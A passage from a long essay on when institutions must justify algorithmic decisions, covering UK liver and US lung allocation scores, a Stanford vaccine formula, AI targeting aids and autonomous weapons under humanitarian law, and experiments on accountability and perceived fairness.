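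Babic and colleagues try a different defence, that a coin flip settled the order. If the procedure was neutral, the racial pattern may just be bad luck. Tom should not believe this. There are roughly 1 followed by 29 zeros ways to choose which 50 of 100 people fill the first 50 places, and only one of them puts all the White patients in front. A broken or rigged draw would be a far better explanation. A hospital therefore can't meet its duty just by announcing that it used chance. It needs an open draw or a record that outsiders can check.

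Babic and colleagues think even a genuine lottery would be the wrong way to run an ordinary organ queue, but that it could be a justifiable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency. They don't explain the difference, but it probably lies in what the institution knows. In the first days of an outbreak, it may have no time to compare thousands of people with similar risks. A transplant service has detailed records of who is close to death, which a lottery would ignore.

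### What the losers are owed

The philosopher John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) helps explain why someone can have a complaint about a decision that did the most good. Broome distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person something. Suppose a surgeon and a bus driver are equally ill and both need a kidney. The lives the surgeon would save are a reason to choose her, but they don't give her a stronger claim than the driver's. On Broome's account, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

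An indivisible good, such as a kidney, can't be shared in proportion to people's claims. When the claims are equal, Broome thinks a lottery is the fairest option left, because everyone at least gets an equal chance. The same reasoning suggests a weighted lottery when claims differ. If one patient's claim has a strength of 3 and another's has a strength of 2, their chances would be 60% and 40%. Broome doesn't think fairness always outweighs other considerations. A hospital might reasonably give the kidney, without a lottery, to the patient it is more likely to save, but it would override the other patient's claim for the sake of a better result.

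This theory concerns what people should get and doesn't require anyone to give them reasons. But it suggests why reasons matter more for indivisible goods. If an agency divides a relief fund, each claimant can see their share and ask whether it is too small. A patient who doesn't get the kidney sees the same result whether the hospital weighed her claim carefully or never looked at her file. She can't know which happened unless somebody tells her how the hospital weighed the claims.

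Norman Daniels and James Sabin begin with the fact that people disagree about how strong the claims are. Reasonable people differ over how far to favour the sickest patients over those who would benefit more, and no principle that they all accept will settle it. Daniels and Sabin therefore propose a standard for the process, which they call accountability for reasonableness and which they developed with health insurers and public health systems in mind. It has four conditions:

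- publicity: the institution publishes its decisions and the reasons for them;
- relevance: fair-minded people could accept those reasons as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources;
- appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the institution revises its policies when new evidence or arguments come up;
- enforcement: someone makes sure that the institution meets the other conditions.

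The relevance condition rules out criteria such as race and red sports cars, but it doesn't settle whether need or benefit should take priority, since fair-minded people defend both. Much therefore depends on publicity and appeal. Publicity applies mainly to the rule. Appeal lets individuals raise challenges, but it doesn't require the institution to write to everyone who loses out. On this account, a transplant service that published a well-argued rule and corrected it when patients found faults would have met most of its obligations.

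### Leaving the choice to juries or chance

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued in *Tragic Choices* (1978) that societies often avoid giving reasons for how they allocate scarce goods, and benefit from doing so. A society first decides how much of a good to provide, then who will get it. Any public rule for the second decision ranks people's lives, which is hard to square with the belief that no value can be put on a life. A society can avoid stating such a rule by handing the cases to something like a jury, whose members represent the community and never explain their decisions, or by drawing lots. Either way, nobody has to announce that a mother of three matters more than a bachelor. Every method conflicts with some value people hold, so societies tend to switch methods once the drawbacks of the current one become too visible.

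Seattle tried something close to the jury in the 1960s, when a committee known as the "God committee" chose which patients would get dialysis. Das cites a later assessment that it relied heavily on judgements of social worth, which were weighted towards economic status and reflected the members' own values and biases. Because the committee didn't have to defend its choices, it could use these judgements without being challenged. In 1972, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. Money solved the problem and better reasons would not have, as Calabresi and Bobbitt's defenders could point out, but attention to how the committee chose probably helped to make the shortage a public issue.

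A lottery is a better way to allocate something scarce without giving reasons. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), the political theorist Peter Stone argues that lotteries are valuable because they keep bad reasons out of a decision, since neither bribes nor prejudice can influence a fair draw. But a lottery also keeps out good reasons, so Stone's argument works best when the people still in contention have equally strong claims, leaving no good reason to choose between them.

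When a hospital decides by fair lottery, it can give a complete answer to a loser who asks "why them and not me?" It had no reason to prefer either person, and the other person's number was drawn. This is about as simple as the justification for a single decision can be. The hospital still has to answer whether it should have held a lottery, who should have been in it, and whether some people deserved better odds, but it has to answer these questions only once, for the rule, rather than in each case.

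### The UK's liver score

Britain already uses chance to allocate livers. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how livers used to go to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose patients by estimated need. In March 2018, the public body NHS Blood and Transplant began offering livers from donors who had died of brain injuries to named patients across the country. These livers make up about half of all donor livers. The rest still go to a nearby centre, where doctors decide who gets them.

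Before the national scheme ranks most adults for a liver, it uses a draw to choose between two lists. The main list is for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The smaller one is for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who need a transplant although their condition has a lower priority. Of the 4,910 livers that reached this stage in the scheme's first seven and a half years, the draw sent 491 to the smaller list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. That matches the 10% chance built into the software. About 8% of the adults joining the non-urgent list had variant syndromes, so one could defend the odds as roughly proportional, as Broome might. But a patient could still object that constant itching deserves a 20% share, and holding a draw doesn't answer that objection.

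The NHS uses a computed score to allocate livers to patients on the main list. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the NHS chose to base it on benefit (giving the liver to whoever will gain the most life) rather than need or utility (giving it to whoever will live longest with it). NHS Blood and Transplant defines the resulting Transplant Benefit Score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer, minus the estimate without a transplant. The effect of counting only five years is easiest to see with invented patients whose survival doctors can predict perfectly.

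| Patient's age | Years of life without a transplant | Years with one | Total gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | 3 | 33 | 30 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 0 |

A rule based on need would select the 62-year-old, one based on utility the 40-year-old, and one based on benefit the 30-year-old. The score is meant to reflect benefit, but it selects the same person as the need-based rule because it leaves out everything that happens after the fifth year.

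Something similar happens in practice with the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm, which counts only the first five years after surgery. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most groups of patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of those years, so survival after surgery hardly affects the ranking. The ranking mostly reflects how soon people would die without a transplant, and younger patients score lower because they tend to survive longer on the list. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. A patient group had warned in 2015, before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger people stood to gain.

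The developers used a five-year cap because longer follow-up data were not readily available, which explains the cap but doesn't justify it. The result may still be justifiable. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced. Livers moved from younger to older patients, but death rates also evened out across ages, which somebody who puts need first might call fair. NHS Blood and Transplant's own figures are less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, and since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The best defence of the ranking was that it served need, which is awkward for the NHS because it had told the public the scheme was based on benefit.

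Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found out by accident that the score existed. Narayanan and colleagues recount that her liver doctors knew little about it, that no doctor could override it and that she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator that a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, had built with his team. It let her see how the score treated people of different ages without having to understand the 28 variables behind it. The rules are public, in NHS Blood and Transplant's 25-page *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), but publishing them does little for patients who can't tell what the rules mean for them.

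The score had another fault, which Meredith could not have found by examining her own case. It predicted that patients with cancer would survive *longer* on the list than otherwise identical patients without it, so for about three years patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) exposed this. The score combined separate statistical models for the two groups, and the mistake showed up only when someone compared the models' predictions across many patients. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022.

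Patients have asked for checks on the algorithm and for information about themselves. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups called for a review of the algorithm by independent experts, a public explanation of how it works, a reassessment of the weight it gives to age, and the inclusion of quality of life in the ranking. One person who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." A formal review then recommended a score based on need, with other measures added, and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. It also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. In *NLOS*, its response to a draft, PSC Support argued that an appeals process could not work until patients could see and understand their scores. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

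The review finished in late 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the paper on the cancer fault, would lead the next phase with Lisa Mumford and put the changes into effect.

The rules for donor hearts have changed faster. Under the old British rules, children waiting for a heart came behind adults when the donor was 16 or older. Urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that it would put urgent children first for suitable adult hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). It expects the change to increase child heart transplants by a third. Critics needed only the rule and the waiting times to make their case,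 not the ranking of any individual child. Some adults will now wait longer, and they can fairly ask for the reasons for the change, as the patients could in the flu example when the hospital switched rules.

### Points for lungs and vaccines

The United States has tried to make the comparison between patients more explicit. In March 2023, its transplant network began allocating lungs through a system called continuous distribution, which it planned to extend to other organs. The older system sorted patients into classes, for instance by their distance from the donor, so someone just outside a boundary could lose to a much less urgent patient just inside it. Continuous distribution gives each patient a single score out of 100. Medical urgency can contribute up to 25 points and expected survival after the transplant another 25. The remaining points reflect things like a blood type that is hard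 to match, being a child, having donated an organ, and how easily the lungs can reach the hospital.

A patient who loses out under this system can see whether urgency, expected survival or distance put her behind the winner, without seeing the winner's records. The weights also make the network's value judgements visible. No medical fact shows that urgency should count exactly as much as survival, so the network has to argue for the weights it chooses. It also has to check how they work together. Later in 2023, it changed the points for blood type because patients with type O were losing out.

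No points system will fit every patient. The United States scores liver transplant candidates by urgency, but a hospital can ask a national board for a higher score if the standard one understates how sick its patient is, as OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* describes. The board follows written guidance, which helps to prevent it from granting exceptions as favours.

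The lung score is fairly complicated, but even a simple rule can go badly wrong. In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals had about 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine for staff in the first round. The first list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents, the junior doctors who did much of the work on the wards. When they protested, hospital leaders blamed a "very complex algorithm". The formula, which journalists soon published, was a short set of rules that people had written by hand. Staff got points for their age and for how common Covid was in their job and department, among other things. Residents were young, and because they moved between departments, they had no fixed location for which to get points.

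Each factor in the formula was reasonable, since older people were in more danger from Covid and departments with more cases exposed their staff to more risk. The hospital could have defended every part of the formula but not the resulting list. A lottery that gave each resident a one-in-ten chance would have vaccinated about 130 of them on average. It would have ignored what the hospital knew about exposure, but it would have done less harm than a formula that misused that information.

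Individual reasons would have exposed this mistake almost immediately. A resident who read "you received no points for your department because we have no department on record for you" would have seen the problem and known how to fix it. So would a manager who had to explain in advance why only seven residents were on the list. Individual reasons would not have exposed the liver score's treatment of cancer, because a patient's own result would have looked normal. Individual justifications can catch a bad rule only if the fault shows up in a single person's record.

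### Every refusal, every patient or only the rule

Justifying every refusal would be impractical for livers. In Britain, 4,419 livers went to the main list over seven and a half years. If only 200 patients were compatible with each one, the score would have ranked a patient below first almost 880,000 times. Few patients would want a letter each time, because a patient passed over for one liver can usually still be offered another. Patients who received offers in their own name had a median of two, and one had 34. A patient on the list needs to know where she stands, what put her there and what might change it.

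Justifying only the rule would not be enough either, because the rule an institution defends may not be the one its software applies. For eight days in September 2019, the liver scheme ran with an untested change that altered how many patients appeared in its rankings. NHS Blood and Transplant had introduced it by accident while updating the systems for kidneys and pancreases. A sound defence of the published policy would not have justified those rankings. A patient's test results can also be out of date or wrong, and she may be the only person who would notice.

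The most reasonable requirement is therefore a public justification of the rule and a short statement for each patient when she joins the list and whenever her position changes substantially. The statement would list the facts about her that the score uses, how they affect her priority and how she can correct them. Software could produce most of each statement, while people could write the public justification. Where doctors choose the recipient, as they do for about half of British livers, a published formula can't explain why one patient was chosen over another. The centre should then record its reasons and be ready to explain them to the patients it passed over. PSC Support says that this discretion has been a lifeline for some patients whom the national score disadvantages. That is a reason to keep it for now, but centres should still have to justify how they use it.

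Scarcity also makes appeals riskier. A bank that reverses a mistaken refusal can lend to one more customer, but when a transplant service reverses one, another patient drops a place and may never find out. If patients who are articulate or have determined doctors win more appeals, they gain at the expense of equally ill patients who say less. PSC Support has called for standard extra points for certain diagnoses, which would help because everyone with the same condition would get the same adjustment. Appeals could then concentrate on factual errors and unforeseen circumstances.

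A trial could test whether the individual statements are worth having. A transplant service could send them to a random half of its patients, then have auditors check the records of both halves. If patients with statements got many more errors corrected, and routine audits had missed those errors, the results would justify the statements. The service would also need to check who had asked for corrections, and whether patients with less education or poorer English were losing places to the rest. If the statements led to almost no corrections, the reason to send them would be respect for people who may die waiting, and the service could show that respect with something much shorter.

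## Whether and how battlefield decisions can be justified

A transplant service can tell waiting patients how it ranks them. The battlefield decisions that Babic and colleagues list are harder to justify because the person affected is usually an enemy or already dead. Commanders may also have only minutes to decide, and much of their evidence is secret.

### What the law already requires

Commanders had to be able to defend their attacks long before they had AI. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has three main rules about attacks:

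- distinction: attackers must direct force only at combatants and military objects, although civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting;
- proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage;
- precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

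States must also investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces.

These rules depend on what a commander could reasonably judge at the time, because nobody knows in advance how an attack will turn out. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark as he retreated, because he feared that Soviet troops would pursue him. In hindsight, the destruction was probably unnecessary. An American tribunal at Nuremberg still acquitted him on that charge in 1948, because he could honestly have thought it necessary given what he knew.

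Governments describe the standard in similar terms today. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, reports in *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that Canada expects commanders to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" about what an attack will contribute. To apply this standard, an investigator has to find out what the commander knew and why it seemed enough. The law therefore requires commanders to have something close to a justification, though not to write one out for every strike.

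Detainees have a stronger right to reasons. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that many states have joined, requires an army that detains someone over the conflict to promptly tell them why, in a language they understand. This matters for AI because armies could use it to help decide whom to detain and for how long. Like a benefits claimant, a detainee is alive, can't opt out, and may know that she has been mistaken for someone else. Detention is therefore the military decision with the clearest case for individual reasons.

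### Who can hear the reasons

It is harder to say who is owed a justification for an attack. In *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, written for a board that advises the Pentagon, Lazar finds it implausible that the American military owes an explanation of its algorithms to the foreigners it attacks, or to its own soldiers, who have to follow orders unless they are obviously unlawful. He considers Congress the best candidate, because elected representatives are supposed to control the military, but he thinks their oversight might succeed without explainable software.

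Lazar adds that international law more plausibly sets standards for results than for processes, since countries already struggle to agree on which results are unacceptable. He underrates the duty to take precautions, which concerns what attackers do before they know the result. But he is probably right that no army will explain its targeting software to the enemy. People other than the enemy can still use the reasons for targeting decisions, at different times.

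| Who receives the reasons | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Before the strike | Cancel it, delay it or choose another weapon |
| Military investigator | After the strike | Find the mistake, discipline those at fault and change procedures |
| Court | Often years later | Decide whether someone committed a crime |
| Legislators with security clearance | When the military approves a system, and at intervals afterwards | Restrict the system or stop paying for it |
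| Survivors, the public and other states | Usually afterwards, in summary | Dispute the facts, seek compensation or press for new rules |

Only reasons given before a strike can save the people it would kill. Reasons given when the military approves a system can affect thousands of strikes, but they can't include the facts about any one of them. The military therefore needs to give reasons both when it approves a system and before each strike.

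Armies can't publish many of their reasons, but they can still be required to give them in secret. Ashley Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) argues that officials who must justify classified decisions to others inside government still gain much of the benefit of public reason-giving, because they are likely to think harder and keep within legal limits. American presidents already have to do something like this for covert action, which requires a written finding and a report to the congressional intelligence committees. A targeting officer could likewise defend a strike to a military lawyer cleared to see the intelligence.

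This arrangement can fail because everyone who hears the reasons may share the same assumptions. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that brutal interrogation methods could be lawful. The department withdrew the main opinion in 2004, soon after it leaked. Writing the reasons down had not stopped the abuse, although it gave critics something specific to refute once they saw the opinion. Secret justifications are therefore more useful when the reader is independent of the writer and can say no.

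### Software that advises and weapons that choose

How much time there is to give reasons depends partly on what the software does. A decision-support system gives people analysis, predictions or recommendations, and a person then decides whether to attack. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some missile-defence systems work this way, supervised by an operator who can stop them. Some loitering munitions, which circle an area looking for targets, need no supervision.

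*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) shows why it matters whether software advises a person or controls a weapon, by considering the same mistake in both cases. Suppose recognition software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the software only advises a guard, the guard can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing. If it controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon may attack before anyone notices the mistake, perhaps beyond the range at which an operator could call it off.

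But having a person involved does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. Thomas Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* discusses the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. Simpson imagines a future version that must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. The operator is formally in control but has no time to assess a single target. It would be unfair to blame her for a mistake, and pointless to ask her to justify each shot. The people who chose to install the system would have to justify that choice instead. That should be fairly easy if the system fires only at incoming missiles over open sea, and much harder if it defends a base in a crowded city.

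Decision support can lead to the same problem more slowly. Israel has used a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to identify targets in Gaza. According to Sullivan, Israeli officials said it could raise the number of targets from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. The Israeli military maintains that people review the suggestions before any attack. If each review took half an hour, 100 targets would require 50 hours of work a day, or just over six eight-hour shifts. An army that can carry out that many strikes can surely provide the reviewers. The number of targets is a poor excuse for not giving reasons when the targets are buildings that will still be there in an hour, though it is a better one when a missile is seconds away.

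More staff will help only if they can disagree with the software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises this concern in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. Software can combine several steps that people used to carry out separately, leaving the user to approve or reject one finished plan. People also tend to trust a machine too much, especially if its answer is what they expected. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. Even if that figure is accurate, 15 of every 100 vehicles with the same score will not be enemy tanks, and the score doesn't show which ones.

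The ICRC accepts that commanders may use such systems, which can help them meet their duty to consider all available information. But it thinks that relying on one output alone to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy the law. Users need to be able to challenge the output, check it against another source and take time to deliberate. American military guidance has recognised "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

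### How much a commander needs to know

Sullivan goes further and argues that commanders need explainable software to meet their legal duties. Distinction may be manageable for a tank, but it is much harder for a civilian who might be taking part in the fighting. American naval guidance says that combatants must make an honest determination from the facts available, and Sullivan doubts that they can do this without knowing what the software's answer is based on. Proportionality is harder still, because software might estimate civilian deaths well but can't easily assess how much a bridge matters to a campaign whose aims change every week. Commanders also can't verify a target properly if they don't know which information made it a target or how the software weighed it.

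This argument shows that a commander needs evidence about the target, but not that she must understand the software's calculations. Suppose software flags a warehouse as an ammunition store. If drone footage shows soldiers unloading shells there, the commander can justify treating it as a military target without knowing how the software found it. She still has to consider the danger to people living nearby, and if her only evidence is a high score from the software, she has little to weigh against their lives.

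She does need one kind of explanation, though, which is a list of the main sources behind each recommendation. Suppose an officer confirms the warehouse by pointing to an intercepted phone call. If the software flagged the building because of the same call, the officer has counted one piece of evidence twice, and the call might have been about something harmless, such as fireworks. The list would prevent this mistake, even if nobody could trace how the software combined the sources.

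Wood and Rebera are more optimistic about opaque systems. They argue that people with good character, trained judgement and a basic knowledge of what a system can do may use it responsibly without fully understanding it. A targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets but miss something that would make a decent officer hold fire. Wood and Rebera also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, which is a good reason to limit how many targets one person reviews in a shift. But trained judgement can't replace a record of the evidence, because an officer who cites only her experience as the reason she fired gives an investigator almost nothing to check.

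### Moves nobody can predict

Insisting on reasons could also cause an army to lose battles. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Many later saw it as the move that won the game. Simpson expects military software to show the same "unpredictable brilliance", and thinks much of its advantage will come from plans that no human commander would have chosen.

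In one of his examples, software recommends sending a tank into a town, where standard practice is to send soldiers on foot. The software may have found that there are hardly any enemy infantry in the streets and that the tank can reach a crucial bridge before the enemy digs in. The commander can't see these calculations, so the plan looks reckless to her. If she rejects every plan she can't defend by normal military standards, she will lose the best ones along with the worst.

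Simpson concludes that responsibility will move from commanders to the people who test and approve the software, since commanders can do little more than check that conditions are suitable for using it. Simpson also concludes that commanders may not trade military success for the comfort of an explanation. A patient may refuse an unexplained treatment and accept a worse result because the risk is hers, but a commander would be making that choice for soldiers who have to obey her, and she has a duty not to expose them to unnecessary danger.

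The second conclusion is persuasive only if the software is better, and people have few chances to find that out in a war. A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing itself 4.9 million times under fixed rules. An army can't practice its next war that way, and Simpson accepts that training can't fully reproduce an enemy who adapts. A surprising plan might be brilliant or might come from a fault that testing missed, and the commander may be unable to tell which.

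The argument also works better for moving troops than for attacks that endanger civilians. Nobody has to weigh civilian deaths to send a tank across an empty town. But if the software recommends bombing an apartment block but can't explain why, the commander can't say what military advantage she expects, so she can't judge whether the deaths would be excessive. Proof that the software usually wins battles wouldn't let her make that judgment, because proportionality applies to each attack. An army could therefore reasonably accept unexplained advice about manoeuvres while refusing it for attacks like this one.

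### Right reasons and good reasons

Some philosophers think an autonomous weapon would be objectionable even if it chose its targets perfectly. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that anyone who decides to kill must do so for the right reasons, and that machines can't because they don't act for reasons at all. Madock's *Robot warfare* (2024) sets out their main examples. One soldier fights in a just war and obeys every rule, but kills because he hates the enemy's race. Another also obeys the rules but is a sociopath, to whom the deaths mean nothing. If it would be wrong to send these men to war, the three argue, it is wrong to send a machine that can't recognise the value of a life either. They treat this as a strong objection that other considerations could outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

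Babic and colleagues emphasize normative reasons, which suggests the opposite conclusion. On their view, the soldier's hatred would be a fact about him and would not make the attack unjustified.

A strike that turns out well by luck helps test both views. Suppose software flags a farmhouse as an enemy command post. In tests, four in ten such flags were right, and the other six marked family homes. The commander has clear drone footage and 20 minutes to spare, but he orders the strike without looking. The farmhouse turns out to be a command post, and only enemy officers die. If he ordered ten strikes this way and each home held five people, he could expect to kill 30 civilians.

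Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can criticise this commander for not caring whether he was about to kill a family. But their principle also counts against a commander who hates the enemy, studies the footage for 20 minutes and strikes only when he is sure. His hatred is a good reason to worry about his next decision, yet this strike seems justified. The principle also fails to separate careful from careless uses of autonomous weapons. It counts equally against launching a weapon at a site after days of surveillance and launching one at a village on a guess, since neither weapon acts for reasons.

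Babic and colleagues' view gives a better answer, but it needs some additions. They base justification on *expected* benefits and harms. On their view the lucky commander's strike was not justified because, given what the commander knew, it was more likely to hit a family than a command post. If any true fact in favour of the strike were enough to justify it, the strike would have been justified, because the farmhouse really was a command post.

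It is harder to judge whether a commander's strike was justified if the footage he ignored showed officers arriving with radios. The footage contained good reasons for the strike before he ordered it, and a lawyer could use them to write a convincing report the next day. Babic and colleagues see no general problem with justifications that people produce afterwards. But a commander who doesn't look at the footage will also strike when it shows children. His decision was unlawful even though the target was lawful, because the duty to take precautions requires him to check the target if he can.

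The law therefore falls between the two views. Investigators don't need to know how the commander felt about his enemies, but they do need to know what evidence he looked at and whether he honestly believed it showed a military target. The best way to establish this is for him to record his evidence before he fires, even if only as a time-stamped list of what he checked. Armies should also review a random sample of strikes that seem to have gone well. If investigators open a file only when civilians die, they will miss commanders who fire on weak evidence but happen to hit military targets.

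### Other objections to killing by machine

Several critics reject the demand for right reasons altogether. Madock imagines a war in which both sides agree to send only machines to an area with no civilians. Nobody dies, but the machines still don't act for the right reasons, so even the least harmful war possible seems wrong under this demand. A defender could reply that the demand concerns decisions to kill people, which nobody makes in that war. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) compares these weapons to driverless cars, which may also have to make life-and-death choices, although few people want to ban them for lacking the right motives.

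A more practical objection is that soldiers often lack the right motives too. Lazar points out that many fight to protect or avenge their friends, and that armies don't investigate what each soldier was thinking. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that it is better to use weapons that can't act for bad reasons than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. Purves and Jenkins have themselves accepted part of this point. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker say that the objection to such weapons "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't kill out of duty can't kill out of malice either.

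A different objection rests on an implied contract between soldiers. On this account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. A commander who sends a machine to kill them breaks the contract. The argument is mainly meant to explain why many people find such weapons repugnant, and it may do so. It is less useful for deciding what to justify, because civilians, whom justifications most need to protect, never joined the contract. Paul Scharre, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, also doubts that soldiers have ever owed their enemies a dignified death. An enemy soldier killed by a shell from 20 miles away gets no more recognition than one killed by a robot.

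### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

For autonomous weapons, most of the justification has to come before launch. Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that explanations would be useful at this stage. Testers could see in simulations which cues a weapon responds to and decide which tasks to give it. Some loitering munitions, for example, look only for radars and can't recognise civilians standing beside them. Using one might be acceptable against a radar in a desert but not against a radar on the roof of a hospital. If the weapon later went wrong, investigators could trace the fault to whoever had approved its use in that setting.

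Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons but would approve them only if they put civilians at less risk than an army without them would, and only if that risk is as low as the technology allows. Saving soldiers by shifting danger onto civilians would not be enough. This standard is a good test for a public justification because an army could report error rates without revealing how the weapon finds its targets. But the rates would have to reflect realistic conditions, including enemies who try to fool the software.

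Governments have been slow to require explanations. NATO's first AI strategy listed "explainability and traceability" among its principles. Sullivan observes that the revised strategy kept the principles but set no specific goals for explainability. A declaration on military AI that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023 calls for transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation, but doesn't mention explainability. Pentagon policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, but this requirement doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate.

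States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023, the parties told a group of experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A committee of the General Assembly backed the effort in November 2025 by 156 votes to five. The five opponents included the United States and Russia.

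The group's draft text would require human judgement and control suited to the context. That would help with weapons that choose their own targets, but the talks don't cover software such as the Gospel, which recommends targets to people. An army could stay outside the new rules by adding someone to approve each attack, as in Simpson's example of the operator holding down a button. To prevent this, an agreement would have to specify how much time and evidence that person must have.

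## Whether required justifications check power, improve decisions and show respect

Babic and colleagues expect a duty to give reasons to restrain the powerful, make people stop and think, and show respect to those who lose out. An operator who has to write down why she approved an attack may look harder at the evidence first, or she may approve it just as quickly and then write something that sounds careful. A hospital or a benefits office could also respond in either way. Researchers have tested parts of each of these three claims.

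### Thinking first or defending afterwards

In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability, which they defined as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements to others. They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under rather narrow conditions. People need to know before they form a judgement that they will have to answer for it, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about how people reached a judgement than about whether it turned out well.

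One of Tetlock's experiments shows why the timing matters. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case, with the incriminating part either first or last. They gave too much weight to whatever they read first, unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them only after they had read the evidence did not prevent this.

People who have to answer for a decision they have already committed to tend to look for arguments that it was right, especially when they expect to be judged on the result. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw studied people who had put money into a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less new money into it than those who expected to be judged on how well the investment did. Thinking harder can also make judgments worse. When Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict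 a student's grades, those who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details about the student.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal and write their reasons. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant strongly affected the decisions, but the written reasons dealt with law and policy. The experiment shows that experienced judges can write respectable reasons for a biased decision. It can't show whether having to write reasons reduced their bias, because every judge had to do so.

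These findings count against the common practice of justifying an automated decision with a letter written after the software has refused a claim. The letter comes too late to change how anyone thought about the claim, and its writer knows which conclusion the employer wants defended. A duty to justify a system before using it fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions much better, as long as the justification's readers know the subject and have not already made up their minds. For officials who decide single cases, an agency could announce in advance that a reviewer will question them about a few of their cases, chosen at random.

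### Feeling fairly treated

Respect is harder to measure, so experimenters usually ask people how fair a decision seems. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about three imaginary decisions. An asylum seeker had asked to move closer to his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student had applied for a master's course. Some participants saw a letter signed by an official, while others saw one that described the decision as fully automated.

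The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the barest letter said only that the mother would not get a place. A second added that the city allocates places under "the applicable regulations", which gave her no information. A third gave the general rule that the city considers the capacity of the chosen centres so as to provide care close to home on the date requested. The two fullest letters applied this rule to her case. One said that her chosen centres were full, and the other said that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

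The table combines the three cases and shows how much each addition raised the average fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave only the result.

| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
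| The rule and why it led to this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

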